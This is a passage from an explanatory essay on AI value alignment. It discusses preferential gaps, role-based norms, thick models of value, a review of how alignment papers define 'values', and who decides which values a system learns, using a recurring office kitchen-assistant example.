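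$$U(a) > U(b), \qquad U(a) < U(b), \qquad U(a) = U(b)$$

So she must prefer one country or be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide the matter, but it might well leave her as torn as before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*, in which a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. They cite empirical studies from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps.

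We can represent a gap by keeping the values separate. Suppose staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, while moving scores 2 and 8. If we rank one option above another only when it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one, neither option ranks above the other. That remains true if the higher salary raises moving's security score to 9. But this rule leaves most difficult choices unranked, so it gives an assistant little guidance.

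An assistant should also respond differently to a gap in someone's values than to its own uncertainty about them. If it doesn't know how much she values freedom, it can ask. If she has no settled way to compare freedom with security, more questions may only push her into inventing one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help her understand her options without trying to steer her towards either.

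They accept that a single score works well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, because people readily trade quality against price or time against comfort. Their objection therefore has little force against a navigation system and much more against a general assistant that tries to optimise someone's whole life.

### Following the norms of a role

Even a perfect model of someone's preferences might not be a good guide to what an AI system should do. People adapt their preferences to bad circumstances, change their minds, and sometimes want to hurt others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which includes admitting when it doesn't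 know what someone wants and refusing to harm other people. It would still learn its user's preferences, but would treat them as evidence about how to do its job.

They argue that chatbot developers already do something like this, although the developers describe it as learning preferences. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. For example, most users might think a chatbot shouldn't generate copyrighted stories, even if they say they would enjoy one that did.

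A kitchen assistant that followed a norm such as "offer food to everyone, and don't single anyone out" would not need to know whether Maya is shy. But Tom lost his biscuit because the last one was offered to the whole room. The norm was sensible, but to apply it well the assistant needed to know what Maya was trying to do.

Critics of the proposal similarly argue that a machine that interprets norms literally will follow them where they make no sense, or exploit their loopholes. To follow the spirit of a norm, they argue, it has to understand what people care about, so it faces much the same inference problem as before. Many norms also depend on human limitations. Letting anyone write to a politician works partly because writing takes effort, but a machine could send a million letters.

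The main answer is that a system would have less to infer, since, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it would need to learn only a limited set of constraints rather than everyone's preferences. Where a norm is incomplete, the system could work out what the people concerned would have agreed to. It could also keep several interpretations open and ask when they conflict. The inference problem is then smaller, but what people would have agreed to still depends on what they want. The answer is most convincing for jobs that already have well-understood rules.

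The people affected may also disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this matters little when a system affects only its user, since people can then use different systems. They think that when a system could harm others, it is easier to agree on minimum standards than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. However, *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that AI systems that follow rule-based moral theories, including theories based on agreement, could pose their own safety risks.

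### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to values written in ordinary language. Zhi-Xuan was a main contributor to both papers, so they are not independent. If a chatbot's only instruction is to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the chatbot could give them, refuse, or explain the ideas without answering. The instruction doesn't show how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty.

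They propose *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value or norm and record how values relate to each other, without prescribing which values people should have. They compare this to grammar, which constrains how we build sentences but not what we say. A model might accept only values in a certain format, or only norms that a community really practises. It might also check whether a norm serves a purpose, such as helping people cooperate, or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission.

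One of their examples comes from a study by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Here are three ways to represent the view of someone who wants it to advise against:

| Representation | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Preference | Advising her against an abortion is better than advising her to have one |
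| Plain text | "Follow Biblical teachings" |
| Thick model | Pay attention to whether she could talk to mentors she trusts, and to how the choice relates to her own faith and conscience |

People who began with the first kind of answer gave the third after the interviewer asked them to reflect. Only the third distinguishes concern for the girl from loyalty to one side of a political argument, and someone on the other side might agree with it. A plain-text method could also have stored that answer, but wouldn't have required people to give one of that kind.

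The participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in a given situation. Klingefjord and colleagues combined these judgements into a *moral graph* of which values people consider wiser in which circumstances. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but weaker evidence that it captures what they value. Someone who sincerely believes that scripture settles the question might feel that the interview had replaced her value with a milder one. The method treats her first answer as something other than a value, which is a normative assumption she might reject. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

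Thick models don't have to replace candidate models. Edelman and colleagues include Oldenburg and Tan's method for learning norms among their examples. A candidate for Maya could be "she pays attention to who hasn't had one", which makes predictions about desks as well as biscuits. The argument that values have structure is mainly a reason to write richer candidates. The argument about roles goes further, because it concerns what a machine should do even when it has the right candidate.

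### What do alignment papers mean by "values"?

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers use the word "value". They started with four widely cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and selected 94 in which value alignment was a central subject. At least two reviewers read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

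The table shows some of the results, with two measures of how well the reviewers agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share of papers | Reviewers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences to stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
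| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Does not specify whose values | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

The reviewers' agreement is weaker than it looks. Two reviewers who answered "no definition" at random for 79% of papers would agree about 67% of the time, not much less than the real reviewers' 75%. The paper reports average agreement of around 85%, but its figures for the 15 questions average about 70%. The finding about preferences is more reliable than the one about definitions, and the finding about unchanging values means very little.

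The choice of papers also affects the results. Three of the four starting papers are about training AI systems on human feedback or preferences, so it isn't surprising that papers citing them use preferences too. But *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, also found that definitions of value alignment were varied, often shallow and sometimes missing.

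Smart and colleagues conclude that researchers who optimise preferences are committed to believing that values are individual, unchanging and reducible to a single scale. This seems too strong, because a researcher can treat preferences as evidence of values without equating the two, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. But if a paper never defines values, readers can't check whether its system has learned them.

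### Is there a fact about what Maya wants?

So far, the critics have assumed that people have values and that the difficulty is representing them properly. Some responses to Armstrong's plan to build a utility function from fragments question this assumption.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that too many parts of the plan are designed by hand. In image recognition, large models with plenty of computing power beat systems that relied on human-designed features, and the same might happen with values. But the post also argues that training a large model to predict people wouldn't be enough, because values appear only at a certain level of description. Someone who wants to be "healthy" might happily accept artificial organs if they worked well, while someone who wants to keep her organs in their present state would refuse. With today's technology, both descriptions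 fit much the same behaviour, so an observer needs something besides behaviour to choose between them.

Steiner's series of posts *Reducing Goodhart* draws a more general conclusion. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it. Applied to AI, it suggests that a machine that learns nearly the right values could still do great harm by pursuing them where they differ from our true values. In the post *Goodhart*, Steiner replies that humans are physical systems without a single fixed set of preferences, so inferring preferences requires choosing a model of the person and her surroundings. Steiner argues that we should make that choice by learning how people want to be modelled.

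On this view, the standard for a description of Maya is whether she endorses being described that way. Once we have chosen a model of her and a way to fit it, there are no further "true preferences" to check the result against.

We can reject some descriptions of what Maya wants, such as the one on which she hates everything she pursues, without believing that exactly one description is correct. This is one reply to the objection that if there were no fact about what she wants, there would be no fact about whether the assistant was serving her badly. Another objection is that her brain might contain the information that her behaviour lacks, but even with a complete brain scan, someone would still have to decide which patterns count as wanting.

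A more practical difficulty is that how Maya wants to be modelled is itself a preference, so the assistant needs a model to learn it. It could start with a rough model and let her correct it, but the result may depend on the starting model. People may also endorse flattering descriptions of themselves. A manager who bullies his staff, for example, might agree that he "has high standards". Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments suggest that approval is weak evidence of accuracy, so endorsement seems safer as a check alongside other evidence than as the only standard.

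### Who writes the list?

If the answer depends partly on how we choose to model people, it matters who chooses. For the kitchen assistant, that might be a programmer who has never visited the office, or a language model trained by a company that Maya has no contact with. Smart and colleagues quote an unusually frank statement from a 2022 paper on training GPT-3 that the training aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

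The office could vote on the list instead, but a majority can overlook what matters to a few people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a kind of discrimination that most raters don't notice. A system that averages everyone's ratings won't learn to avoid it. They suggest giving the people most affected more weight, or in some cases a veto. In the office, those people would include Tom, who could have mentioned his late break.

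Gabriel and Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle* that developers also owe people the right kind of justification for the values they choose, and that it isn't enough to say that a system follows its user's intentions or is helpful, honest and harmless.

Explicit candidate models make it easier to ask for such a justification. Maya can read "a shyness that she regrets" and deny it, and Tom can see that nobody has considered him. If the assistant used a reward model that only produced a number, they might notice the assistant behaving oddly but not know which assumption was responsible. One reader of the comments on Armstrong's agenda worried that people would reject values inferred by a model they couldn't understand, just because something had imposed those values on them.

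But a readable model can still be wrong, like the one that included sustainability among the values of a driver who didn't care about it. Few people would read a list as long as the 68 norms that Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer considered, let alone argue about each one. And if Maya does object, it matters only if someone is required to change the list in response.
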